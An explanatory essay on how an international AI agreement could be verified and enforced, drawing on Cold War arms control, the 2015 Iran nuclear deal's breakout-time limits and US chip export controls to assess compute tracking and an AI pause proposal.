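# What makes an AI treaty workable: verification, enforcement and the inputs that can be monitored

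## How an agreement is supposed to reduce risk, and the tests it must pass

An international agreement on advanced AI would commit states to shared limits on how they and the companies under their jurisdiction develop the most capable AI systems. Its proponents usually fear that such systems could cause catastrophic harm, up to human extinction, and point out that a law in one country does not bind a developer in another. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals and distinguishes three components: rules that define what the parties commit to, an institution that settles disputes and penalises violations, and technical mechanisms for checking and enforcing compliance, such as chip tracking and on-site inspection.

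An agreement can have all of this and still not reduce risk. Whether it does depends largely on its theory of change, the chain of steps by which signing the agreement is supposed to lower risk.

### From signature to lower risk

For an AI treaty to reduce risk, several states must first want a limit, either because they fear the same harm or because each fears a surprise from the others. They must then agree on a rule that restrains the activity causing the harm. If a party breaks the rule, the others must detect the breach and respond while a response can still change the outcome. Finally, somebody must use the time gained, for instance to learn how to build AI systems safely or to set up bodies able to govern them, because otherwise the treaty only postpones the danger.

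If each of these six steps holds with a probability of 80 percent, independently of the others, all six hold about 26 percent of the time. Real steps are not independent, since a state that badly wants the limit will also accept more inspection. An imperfect agreement can also do some good. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, note that few arms control agreements have had no violations at all, and that partly successful ones have still reduced harm.

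Even getting states to want a limit is hard. Scharre and Lamberth call arms control the exception among states because it requires some trust, which is scarcest in the intense military competition where restraint would help most. A weapon's military value is the biggest factor in whether a state will give it up. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies this to AI. Two rivals who expect the race to stay close may both value early warning of what the other is building, but a state that expects its lead to become permanent gains nothing by giving warning. Daley therefore considers a modest bargain in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, with no cap on what either builds. This bargain would involve the same chain of steps, but it would reduce surprise rather than development.

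### What outsiders can count

Developers make a modern AI model by training it. A program processes enormous amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model does its task better. One continuous process of this kind is called a training run. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs: data, algorithms (the procedures that turn data into a capable model) and compute (the processing that chips do). Skilled people combine these inputs.

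The relevant chips are AI chips, which are high-end processors for AI work. A data centre is the building that houses them, along with their power supply, cooling and networking. A large training run takes thousands of chips, linked so that they act as one cluster. Compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a chip. The size of a run is its total FLOP, and the speed of the hardware is measured in FLOP per second. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, on a cluster that sustains 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule applies.

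Treaty designers prefer compute to the other inputs because it is physical. Sastry and colleagues list four properties of compute. Large-scale training is detectable because it uses thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Hardware is excludable, meaning that a government can prevent someone from obtaining chips. It is also quantifiable, and very few firms can make it. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. As a rule of thumb, they equate a 10-megawatt facility with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, or the processing power of 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

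An algorithm has none of these properties. A researcher can memorize it or send it in a message, and many people can use it at once without depriving each other of it. Data and trained models are about as easy to copy, and intentions leave even fewer traces.

Chips resemble nuclear material in several of these respects, and arms control has half a century of practice with nuclear material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that both have civil and military uses, are expensive to make, come in countable quantities and pass through few suppliers. It also notes that passive detectors at borders can pick up nuclear material, because it is radioactive, but can't pick up a crate of AI chips. That is one reason to track chips from the factory onwards. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour tracking chips over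 searching for secret data centres, because such sites are hard to find and developers may increasingly be able to spread one training run across many of them.

Counting chips establishes how much a state could do, but not what it is doing. Daley observes that the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, and nothing visible from outside the site distinguishes these uses. To identify the use, a monitor must get closer to the work itself.

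### The six tests

The questions below turn the steps of the chain into tests for any proposed agreement. They are this reference's own synthesis, not an established standard.

- *Relevance:* does the rule limit the source of the harm? A cap on training compute passes only as far as large training runs are where dangerous capabilities come from, and compute is an imperfect proxy for danger.
- *Observability:* can the other parties tell whether a state is keeping the rule, at undeclared sites as well as declared ones, without learning so many of its secrets that it refuses to take part?
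- *Timeliness:* do detection and response together take less time than the violator needs?
- *Enforceability:* is there a response that removes the gain or outweighs it, and will anybody carry it out?
- *Tractability:* are there willing parties, tools that work now, and a first step small enough to take soon?
- *Durability:* does the arrangement survive better algorithms, cheaper hardware and a change of government?

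Older criteria partly overlap with these tests. Scharre and Lamberth reviewed cases from ancient prohibitions to land mines and explain success by desirability (a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness) and feasibility. Feasibility depends on how clear the rule is about what it forbids, whether states can comply in practice, whether compliance can be verified, and how many states must consent. Attempts to limit submarine warfare in the early twentieth century failed because compliance was impractical. States showed restraint at first but abandoned it once they found how hard the limits were to observe in combat.

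Relevance hardly comes up in that tradition, because a ban on blinding lasers applies to the weapon itself. An AI agreement would apply to an input, and that input can become a weaker indicator of danger. A more efficient algorithm gets more capability out of the same compute. Daley adds that a model can gain new abilities without a new training run, by reasoning for longer when people use it. Sastry and colleagues warn of dangerous narrow models that need little compute. All three problems grow with time, so they also affect durability. On enforcement, Koopmanschap and Barten note that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, more actors become able to commit one.

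In a more sweeping objection from the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, a critic of AI arms control calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. The critic sees AI as a general-purpose capability and the rivalry as an industrial one over compute, factories, talent and energy. That description is fair, but inspectors can count two of those four inputs. The objection is stronger on tractability, because a state that caps its chips, unlike one that gives up missiles, also gives up part of its civilian economy, and its own companies will object.

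Tractability also depends on tools, and Scher and Thiergart think the vast majority of the verification methods they reviewed need years of research and development before they are ready. They remain hopeful because people can stand in for missing technology. Inspectors can enter a data centre, count the chips and install cameras without any new invention, provided the government is willing to let them in.

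### Detection in time to respond

Verification is the process by which one party judges whether another is keeping the rules. How good it has to be was the central dispute of Cold War arms control. The best-known answer came from Paul Nitze, who led the US delegation when talks opened in 1981 on what became the INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement by which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range nuclear missiles. In Senate hearings, he said verification is effective if the United States would detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and so "deny the other side the benefit of the violation" (quoted in Hafemeister 2005, *Presidential Report to the Congress*).

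This standard does not require inspectors to find everything, as Nitze said in a December 1987 address reproduced in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). The Soviets might well hide a missile somewhere. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, could offer hope of ruling that out, and Washington did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right on American soil. But a hidden force would need test flights, trained crews and bases, all of which the United States could detect. According to the press report *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, he told senators that such a force would become less reliable with every year it went untested.

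Events supported Nitze's view fairly well. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty. But 72 undeclared SS-23 missiles were in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, and the United States first learned of them in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was scrapping its own. The executive branch called this a probable Soviet violation but still judged, in a March 1993 report, that the treaty had strengthened Western security. By that judgment, a verification regime could pass Nitze's test even though it had missed 72 missiles.

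AI makes the test harder to pass. A concealed missile decays, but a trained model is a file that its owner can copy widely and use immediately, so missing one prohibited training run may be enough for verification to fail. If monitors discover the run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, Daley writes, they have "information, not a warning." In 1992, Secretary of State James Baker added to Nitze's definition a requirement that verification reveal patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk. For compute, such a pattern might be a series of runs just over the limit or the gradual removal of chips from the registered stock.

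Nitze's standard can be written as a condition on three lengths of time:

detection time + response time < breakout time

Breakout time is how long a violator would need to get from the permitted level to the dangerous one. Negotiators built the limits of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal around it. For a secret training run, it depends on hardware. The cluster in the earlier example needed 29 days for 10^25 FLOP. If monitors take 15 days to notice the run and governments take 20 to agree on a response, the response comes six days too late. Halving the number of chips the violator can get doubles the breakout time to 58 days, which leaves the same monitors and governments 23 days to spare. A limit on chips can therefore give a slow verification system enough time to work. Undeclared chips shorten the breakout time, and enough of them can make even a fast system too slow. If the violator has to gather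 the chips first, governments have more time to respond, provided that someone is monitoring the chips.

Response time depends mostly on politics. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, divides verification into three questions: whether anyone can detect illegal activity, who decides that it is illegal, and what the response should be. Only detection is a technical question. Ifft, who sat on US delegations to several arms reduction negotiations, judges the response to violations "probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes" and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran as examples. Perkovich and Acton (2010), in *Enforcement and the Relative Silence on Verification*, likewise hold that enforcement is harder and more important than verification for a world without nuclear weapons.

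### When cheating does not pay

Enforcement can also work before any breach, by making cheating a bad bet. Let p be the chance that the other parties detect a violation in time, G the gain from a violation that succeeds, and C the penalty for one that fails. A violator who escapes keeps G. One who does not escape loses the gain and pays C. The expected value of cheating is (1 − p)G − pC, and if keeping the rules counts as zero, cheating is a losing bet when

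pC > (1 − p)G

If the probability of detection is 0.8, the penalty has to exceed a quarter of the gain from cheating. At 0.5 it has to exceed the whole gain, at 0.2 four times the gain, and at 0.05 19 times the gain. Better detection is therefore a substitute for harsher punishment, which is useful because states find it difficult to arrange harsh punishment of a great power.

The condition assumes that governments respond to every violation detected in time. If they act on only half of the violations they detect, the effect on deterrence is the same as halving the detection rate. A detection rate of 0.8 then gives an effective p of 0.4, and the necessary penalty rises from a quarter of the gain to one and a half times the gain.

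The model leaves out a good deal. Deterrence depends on the violator's own estimate of p. According to an article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009), the loss from noncompliance must exceed the benefit, but the other parties will not know what odds the violator assumed. Penalties also hurt the states that impose them, so C may be much smaller in practice than on paper. In war, according to Scharre and Lamberth, fear of reprisal restrains armies more than world opinion does. The equivalent reprisal here would be to resume one's own training runs, which punishes the violator by restarting the race. A government that expects lasting dominance from a successful run may put G so high that no penalty suffices, while one that believes the run could end in catastrophe for everybody would see little gain in it. The model also omits fear and false alarms. A state may cheat because it suspects the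 other side of cheating, and repeated false alarms damage the confidence that keeps honest parties in the agreement. A study of verification from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, treats building this confidence as equal in importance to deterrence and warns that the two purposes can conflict.

### Three inspections or seven

Negotiators faced most of these difficulties in the nuclear test ban talks between 1958 and 1963. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union wanted to stop all tests. In the summer of 1958 their scientists met in Geneva and concluded that 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the dispute over inspections that followed. An underground test can look like an earthquake on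 a seismograph, so Washington insisted on sending inspectors to suspicious sites, and Moscow resisted. New American data then suggested that the Geneva scientists had been too optimistic about telling tests from earthquakes. The data turned out to be wrong, but by then critics had worked out elaborate ways the Soviets might cheat.

The dispute narrowed to how many inspections to allow each year. American officials began with 20, later treated eight to ten as enough to deter cheating, and in February 1963, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, came down to seven. Moscow would accept two or three. Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five. The newspaper story *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* reported that in April the two Western ambassadors offered Khrushchev a total of about 30 inspections over seven years, or just over four a year. He had already hinted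 that he might withdraw even the offer of two or three.

Seven inspections would have deterred secret tests better than three, though neither number would have made detection nearly certain. The original 20 inspections were meant to sample 20 percent of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such events a year. Suppose that ten of the 100 were secret tests, that inspectors chose sites at random, and that a visit always exposed a test. The chance of catching at least one test would then be 27 percent with three inspections and 53 percent with seven. By the deterrence condition, the penalty would have to be about 2.7 times the gain with three inspections and slightly less than the gain with seven. If there were only one secret test, the chances of catching it would fall to 3 and 7 percent. Real inspectors would have done better than chance because they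 would have had intelligence to guide them.

Seismologists could not have said which figure was adequate, and Daley reads both as political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara made such a judgment openly when he argued that the United States ran a greater risk without a test ban than with an imperfectly verified one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed, and they had enough influence to defeat a treaty in the Senate.

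Khrushchev complained that the inspection system was a way to bring spies into the Soviet Union. He had some grounds for this, since Eisenhower valued inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society. In his memoirs, Khrushchev gave another reason for objecting: inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." Monitoring AI compute would raise the same problem. Records showing whether a training run stayed below a threshold could also reveal how fast a state can mobilise its chips and which sites do secret work. Daley expects a cycle in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, the restrictions leave doubt, and opponents at home use the doubt to demand more access, which revives the fear.

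In 1963 the governments got around the inspection problem by narrowing the ban. On 2 July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections and proposed to ban tests only in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. The Arms Control Association recounts that he thought this feasible because it avoided the inspection question. The parties could monitor those environments from outside each other's territory. They agreed on a text after 12 days of talks in Moscow and signed it on 5 August. The treaty passed the test of observability because it left out underground explosions, the only category that required intrusive inspection.

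How well the treaty meets the relevance test depends on the harm in question. It worked well against radioactive fallout because the superpowers stopped testing in the atmosphere, although France and China continued. It did little against the arms race, and Burr and Montford conclude that it even helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine.

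## The 2015 Iran nuclear deal: limits set by the time a violator would need

The 1963 test ban was verifiable because it left out the tests that required inspectors. The governments that negotiated with Iran half a century later could not leave out uranium enrichment, because it was the activity that worried them. But enrichment also makes fuel for power reactors, and Iran claimed a right to it, so they agreed to limits based on how long Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb.

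In July 2015 Iran concluded the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (JCPOA) with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. Iran kept a smaller enrichment programme, and the other parties lifted their nuclear-related sanctions. The limits kept Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, at about a year. Jon Wolfsthal, who served on Obama's National Security Council, later explained that the breakout time should be long enough for other countries to respond, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

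### How the limits add up to a year

The isotope uranium-235 makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium, less than 5 percent of power-reactor fuel and about 90 percent of weapons-grade uranium. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed. Engineers count the effort in separative work units, and the breakout time follows by division:

breakout time = work needed for one bomb ÷ (number of centrifuges × work per centrifuge per year)

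The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* gives figures as of autumn 2015. Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, did about 0.79 units of enrichment work a year. Making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from natural uranium took about 4,000 units. The deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 IR-1s, which together could do that much work in about a year. A violator who started with low-enriched uranium, at about 3.5 percent, would need only 955 more units because most of the work would already have been done.

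| IR-1 centrifuges | From natural uranium | From low-enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 (running before the deal) | 6.8 months | 1.6 months |
| 6,104 (installed under the deal) | 10 months | 2.4 months |
| 5,060 (allowed to enrich) | 12 months | 2.9 months |

Cutting the number of centrifuges would not have been enough, because Iran already had 8,306 kilograms of low-enriched gas ready for further enrichment, and one bomb takes 1,053. The deal capped the stock at 300 kilograms for 15 years, so that a violator would have to do most of the enrichment starting from natural uranium. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center warned that if the stock grew by about 100 kilograms a month, the breakout time would fall to half a year within a few months, even with no new centrifuges.

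Under a third limit, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent for 15 years. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the effort needed to reach weapons grade, even though 20 percent is still far below that level. Before an interim agreement in 2013, Iran held about 200 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent, and its breakout time was two to three months.

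One critic objected that Iran would keep some 14,000 surplus centrifuges in storage and would surely use them in a breakout. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* replied that installing, balancing and spinning up thousands of machines takes considerable time, and that the US estimate relied on this delay. Breakout estimates also depended on other assumptions. Shortly before the deal, Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, published his own calculation in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. He assumed that a bomb requires 5,000 units of work and that each centrifuge does one unit per year. For the 6,500 centrifuges then under discussion, he got nine months, or seven to eight if Iran kept 500 kilograms of low-enriched gas. For 5,060 centrifuges, his assumptions also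 give about 12 months, because his higher figure for the work per bomb offsets his higher figure for each machine's output.

### Monitoring the supply chain as well as the plants

All these estimates assume that Iran would use its declared plants. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US government long thought Iran more likely to use a secret one. The monitoring rules, annexed to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), therefore also covered the supply of uranium ore and centrifuge parts. Inspectors could track all uranium ore concentrate from production or import to the conversion plant for 25 years. For 20 years they could count, number and monitor two centrifuge components, rotor tubes and bellows, along with the equipment that makes them. To run a secret plant, Iran would have needed secret sources of both ore and rotors, and each would have given inspectors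 another chance to detect the violation.

The deal gave inspectors daily access to Natanz, the main enrichment site, for 15 years. They used electronic seals that transmitted their status and instruments that measured enrichment continuously, and they kept stored centrifuges under constant surveillance. Iran was allowed to enrich uranium only at Natanz, so enrichment anywhere else was a breach whatever its purpose, and inspectors did not have to judge intentions. A rule about location would simplify AI inspections in the same way, since the same cluster can serve permitted and forbidden uses.

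The agreement also set deadlines for disputes over undeclared sites. The IAEA first had to give its reasons and ask for an explanation. If it then requested access and could not settle the matter with Iran within 14 days, a Joint Commission of the eight parties had seven days to advise on a solution, by consensus or by five votes. Iran then had three days to carry it out. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU together held five votes, so Iran could not block access even with Chinese and Russian support. The procedure took up to 24 days, which was short compared with the year a violator would have needed, but long enough for the AI cluster in the earlier example to complete most of its 29-day run.

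### Sanctions that return unless the Council votes to stop them

A party that suspected a breach could complain to the Joint Commission. The commission, the foreign ministers and an advisory board had 35 days in all to resolve the complaint, unless the parties agreed to more time. If they failed, the complaining state could notify the UN Security Council, which then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. Without one, the old UN sanctions returned automatically, a mechanism diplomats called snapback. A permanent member of the Council can normally veto sanctions, but here it could veto only the resolution that would keep them lifted. Russia and China therefore could not block the sanctions, and the United States, Britain or France could each restore them alone.

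These steps would use up about six months of the year. Access to a disputed site could take 24 days. Heinonen expected laboratory results from environmental samples to take at least two months, and a second round of samples another month. The complaint and the snapback would add 65 days. That would leave about six months for the sanctions to work or for governments to try something else. Heinonen, writing before the terms were final, expected only three or four months to remain.

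Snapback was poorly suited to small breaches, however. Iran had stated in the agreement that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying, so a government that used snapback had to expect to lose the limits on Iran's nuclear program. The mechanism would also expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, and it could be used only against Iran. If Washington broke its promise to keep sanctions lifted, Iran could complain to the same commission, but its only real remedy was to stop complying itself.

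### What inspectors found and what governments did

In January 2016 the IAEA certified that Iran had carried out its first commitments. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Iran had by then eliminated 98 percent of its uranium stockpile and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, two-thirds of the total. Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* reports that the Trump administration at first certified Iran's compliance every 90 days. In January 2019 the US director of national intelligence still put the breakout time at about a year.

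President Trump announced the US withdrawal from the deal in May 2018 and brought back US sanctions. A year later Iran began to exceed the deal's limits step by step. It told the IAEA in advance what it would do, and inspectors verified the breaches from July 2019 on. By June 2020 estimates of the breakout time had fallen to between three and six months. In March 2022 a State Department official put it at as little as one week, and in May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged it "probably less than one week."

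Iran has also not let inspectors monitor its centrifuge production since early 2021, so nobody outside Iran can say whether it has made more centrifuges than it installed at declared sites. Iran Watch calculates that if Iran had made 10 percent more than it installed there up to May 2025, it would now have more than 1,300 spare advanced machines.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. Iran suspended cooperation, and the European powers used snapback to restore UN sanctions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025). A second war began on 28 February 2026. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.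 Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant that month but have not seen the bombed sites. On 15 November an Iranian deputy foreign minister ruled out access until the war has definitively ended, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

The IAEA now cannot locate 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. It has also lost track of about 8,600 kilograms of less enriched material. Its inspectors were at Iranian facilities almost every day before June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They have never inspected an enrichment plant near Isfahan that Iran declared shortly before the first war, and JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports that they don't know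 exactly where it is.

Verification worked for as long as Iran admitted the inspectors. They confirmed that Iran was complying, and when it later exceeded the limits, they measured by how much. No public evidence has emerged that Iran enriched uranium in secret for a weapon. Governments also had plenty of warning, because Iran took almost three years to cut its breakout time from a year to about a week, and did so mostly openly. But they could not agree on how to respond. The United States had already reimposed its own sanctions while Iran was complying, so it had little left to threaten Iran with, and the Europeans did not trigger snapback until the year it expired.

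Iran learned to run better centrifuges, and that may be hard to undo. State Department officials estimated that even a full return to the limits would leave its breakout time below a year. Inspectors have also lost some of their standing as neutral observers, which may be hard to restore. Military strikes have twice followed IAEA findings, and Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. When the United States offered a 20-million-dollar reward this month for information on the programme, Iran complained, much as Khrushchev had, that inspectors might become spies.

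### Breakout time as the limit for an AI pause

A proposal published in September 2026, shortly before that month's US–China summit, would apply the Iran deal's method to an AI pause. It bases its limit on the time needed to build a dangerous system, whereas most pause plans set a maximum level of capability or compute. It counts a system as dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or can help people carry out an attack with biological weapons. Developers could keep only models that a skilled, well-funded team would still need two to three years to turn into such a system.

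This is longer than Iran's one-year limit because the author wants to be confident of one real year, given how slowly institutions respond, and thinks an estimate of three years could easily turn out to be one. By the same logic, an estimate of one year might turn out to be four months.

The limit would combine a cap on the strength of permitted models with a cap on the number of chips each holder may have, and a regulator could loosen one cap by tightening the other. In the proposal's example, a pause that allows GPT-6, OpenAI's current flagship, and N chips per holder might give the same breakout time as one that allows Fable 5.0, an earlier Anthropic model, and 2N chips per holder. The example is illustrative and not based on measurements.

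The limit would also change in response to events. If somebody leaked a method that made training 20 percent more efficient, the authority in charge could order developers to delete the strongest permitted models and return to the previous generation. If a rogue developer released a forbidden model to the public, the authority could reduce the number of chips everybody is permitted. The author already favours deleting GPT-6 and Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable 5.1.

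The proposal is right that the main difference from uranium is that AI models help researchers build better AI models, whereas enriched uranium does not make centrifuges spin faster. Suppose the first quarter of the way to the dangerous level takes 12 months and each later quarter takes half as long as the one before. The whole distance then takes 22.5 months, although extrapolating from the first quarter would give 48. A pause at the three-quarter point would leave a breakout time of six weeks. Pausing three months earlier, at the halfway point, would leave 4.5 months, which is three times as long.

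Uranium has a milder version of this property, since most of the effort comes before it reaches 20 percent enrichment. But physicists can calculate how much work remains at each level. For AI, the halving in this example is a guess, and any other figure would be too.

AI chips are harder to account for than centrifuges were. Iran had about 19,500 centrifuges in 2015, nearly all at two sites, and inspectors could keep the surplus under seal in one hall. A large stock of AI chips is already spread among many owners, and no international body counts them. The few companies at the top of the supply chain could help track new chips but not the ones they have already sold. Iran Watch's estimate of hidden centrifuges was based on a four-year gap in monitoring at the factory. An AI agreement would start with a similar gap covering every chip made so far.

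Open-weight models that developers have already released weaken the plan further. Anyone can download their weights, so no authority can recall them, and a violator can always start from the best one available. The proposal estimates that these models are six to eight months behind the leading closed ones, and that the frontier is one to two years from full self-improvement at the current pace. Even if every company deleted its closed models, a violator working at that pace would need only 18 to 32 months to reach full self-improvement. Deletion alone would meet the two-year target only on the more hopeful estimates, and would not give three years on any of them. Any further time would have to come from limits on chips.

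Inspectors would also struggle to confirm that a company had deleted a model. The IAEA could weigh the uranium that Iran gave up and seal the centrifuges it took out of use. A company can show an empty server, but it can't prove that nobody kept a copy.

### Whether anyone can estimate the time

Estimates of Iran's breakout time were fairly precise because inspectors had counted the machines and weighed the uranium. In *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, Albright and Burkhard put it at 3.8 months in February 2020, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6. A few months later, the Arms Control Association gave a wider range of three to six months, partly because Iran was using several hundred advanced centrifuges that had no long operating record. The United States reportedly kept its own IR-1 centrifuges to test its assumptions.

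Nobody has an equivalent for AI. The direct test would be to give a team the permitted models and chips and see how long the team takes to reach the dangerous level, but that would create the system the pause is supposed to prevent. Researchers could measure parts of the problem, such as how much a given model speeds up engineering work, but they would still have to guess how much work remains.

The JCPOA's negotiators did not have to write a breakout estimate into the agreement, which limits centrifuges, uranium stockpiles and enrichment levels but never mentions breakout time. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that the concept was a framework for structuring the negotiations and also helped win domestic support for the deal. An AI treaty could work the same way. Its text would cap chips and list permitted models, and negotiators would use the breakout estimate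 only to decide how strict the caps should be, with a wide margin for error.

That works less well for a limit that is meant to be adjusted over time. Each adjustment would need a new estimate, and the side that stood to lose more would have a strong reason to dispute the figures. Under the Iran deal, five votes out of eight could settle a dispute. In an AI treaty between the United States and China, each would have one vote, so a disagreement would end in a tie.

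## US chip export controls: tracking hardware without the other side's consent

Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to export the best AI chips, or the machines that make them, to China. These export controls are the largest working attempt to govern AI through its hardware, but they are not a treaty. China has not agreed to them, admits no inspectors and gets nothing in return, and the United States does not limit its own chips. The United States also wants to hold back a military rival, whereas a treaty would address a danger that both countries share. Still, the controls provide four years of evidence on whether a government can keep track of chips after they leave the factory.

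### Where to count new chips

An AI chip passes through six steps before anyone can train a model on it.

| Step | What happens | Who dominates it |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Machines print circuit patterns on silicon wafers with light | ASML, the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet machines |
| Fabrication | A factory builds up the processor's circuits layer by layer | TSMC |
| High-bandwidth memory | Memory makers stack chips so that the processor can read data quickly | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
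| Packaging | A packager joins the processor and its memory stacks on one base | TSMC |
| Assembly | Manufacturers build the finished chips into servers | Foxconn, Quanta, Dell, Supermicro and others |
| Sale | The designer sells to server makers and cloud companies, which resell or rent | Nvidia, followed by a large number of resellers |

The best place to count AI chips is at packaging, the step that completes them, because afterward they go to many different owners. TSMC makes and packages most of Nvidia's chips, so one company's records cover most of the supply.

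Memory deliveries provide an independent check on the packager's chip count. Nvidia's H200 carries six stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If the packager reports a million H200s, the memory makers should have delivered about six million stacks for them, plus some for faulty units. A secret order of 50,000 chips would leave 300,000 stacks unexplained. Inspectors in Iran similarly tracked both uranium ore and centrifuge rotors, so that anyone cheating would have to falsify two sets of records.

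A chip registry would continue the count after chips leave the factory. Each chip would receive an identity at packaging, and every later owner would report where it is and who buys it next. Inspectors could then check a site by looking for a random sample of the chips listed there. If 5 percent of the listed chips are missing, a sample of 60 will include at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time. If only 1 percent are missing, inspectors would need a sample of about 300 to have the same chance. The method fails if the owner can bring chips back for the visit or copy their identities.

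Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These disclosures may give Malaysia part of a national registry.

### The rules since 2022

The controls of 7 October 2022 applied to chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower links and was therefore legal to sell in China. On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department closed this gap by dropping the link-speed criterion. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export-control office, says both sets of rules are meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make its own.

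Most of these chips come from Taiwan, so American law would not normally apply to them. The United States claims jurisdiction over them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods that foreign companies make with American technology or tools. In December 2024 the bureau widened this claim and added controls on high-bandwidth memory with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024). A month later, *Implementation of additional due diligence measures for advanced computing integrated circuits* (2025) required chip factories and packagers to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless their customer is an approved designer or they can show otherwise.

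Policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The formal rule followed on 15 January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists its conditions, including that shipments to China could not exceed half of what American customers received and that an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first. In The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three unnamed people say that the head of the bureau pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

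In July, Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, still called H200 deliveries negligible. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in a single quarter, but on 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Beijing was also restricting imports to encourage companies to use Chinese processors. Financial Express, relaying Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That figure is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in sales, which would cover only 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each.

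### A limit on renting

A Chinese company can train a model on chips without importing them, by renting them in another country. Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

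The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores just under 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 H100s. That is few for a large training run. The cluster in the first section's example, which took 29 days to perform 10^25 FLOP, corresponds to 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed. At the same efficiency, 750 H100s would take almost 13 months.

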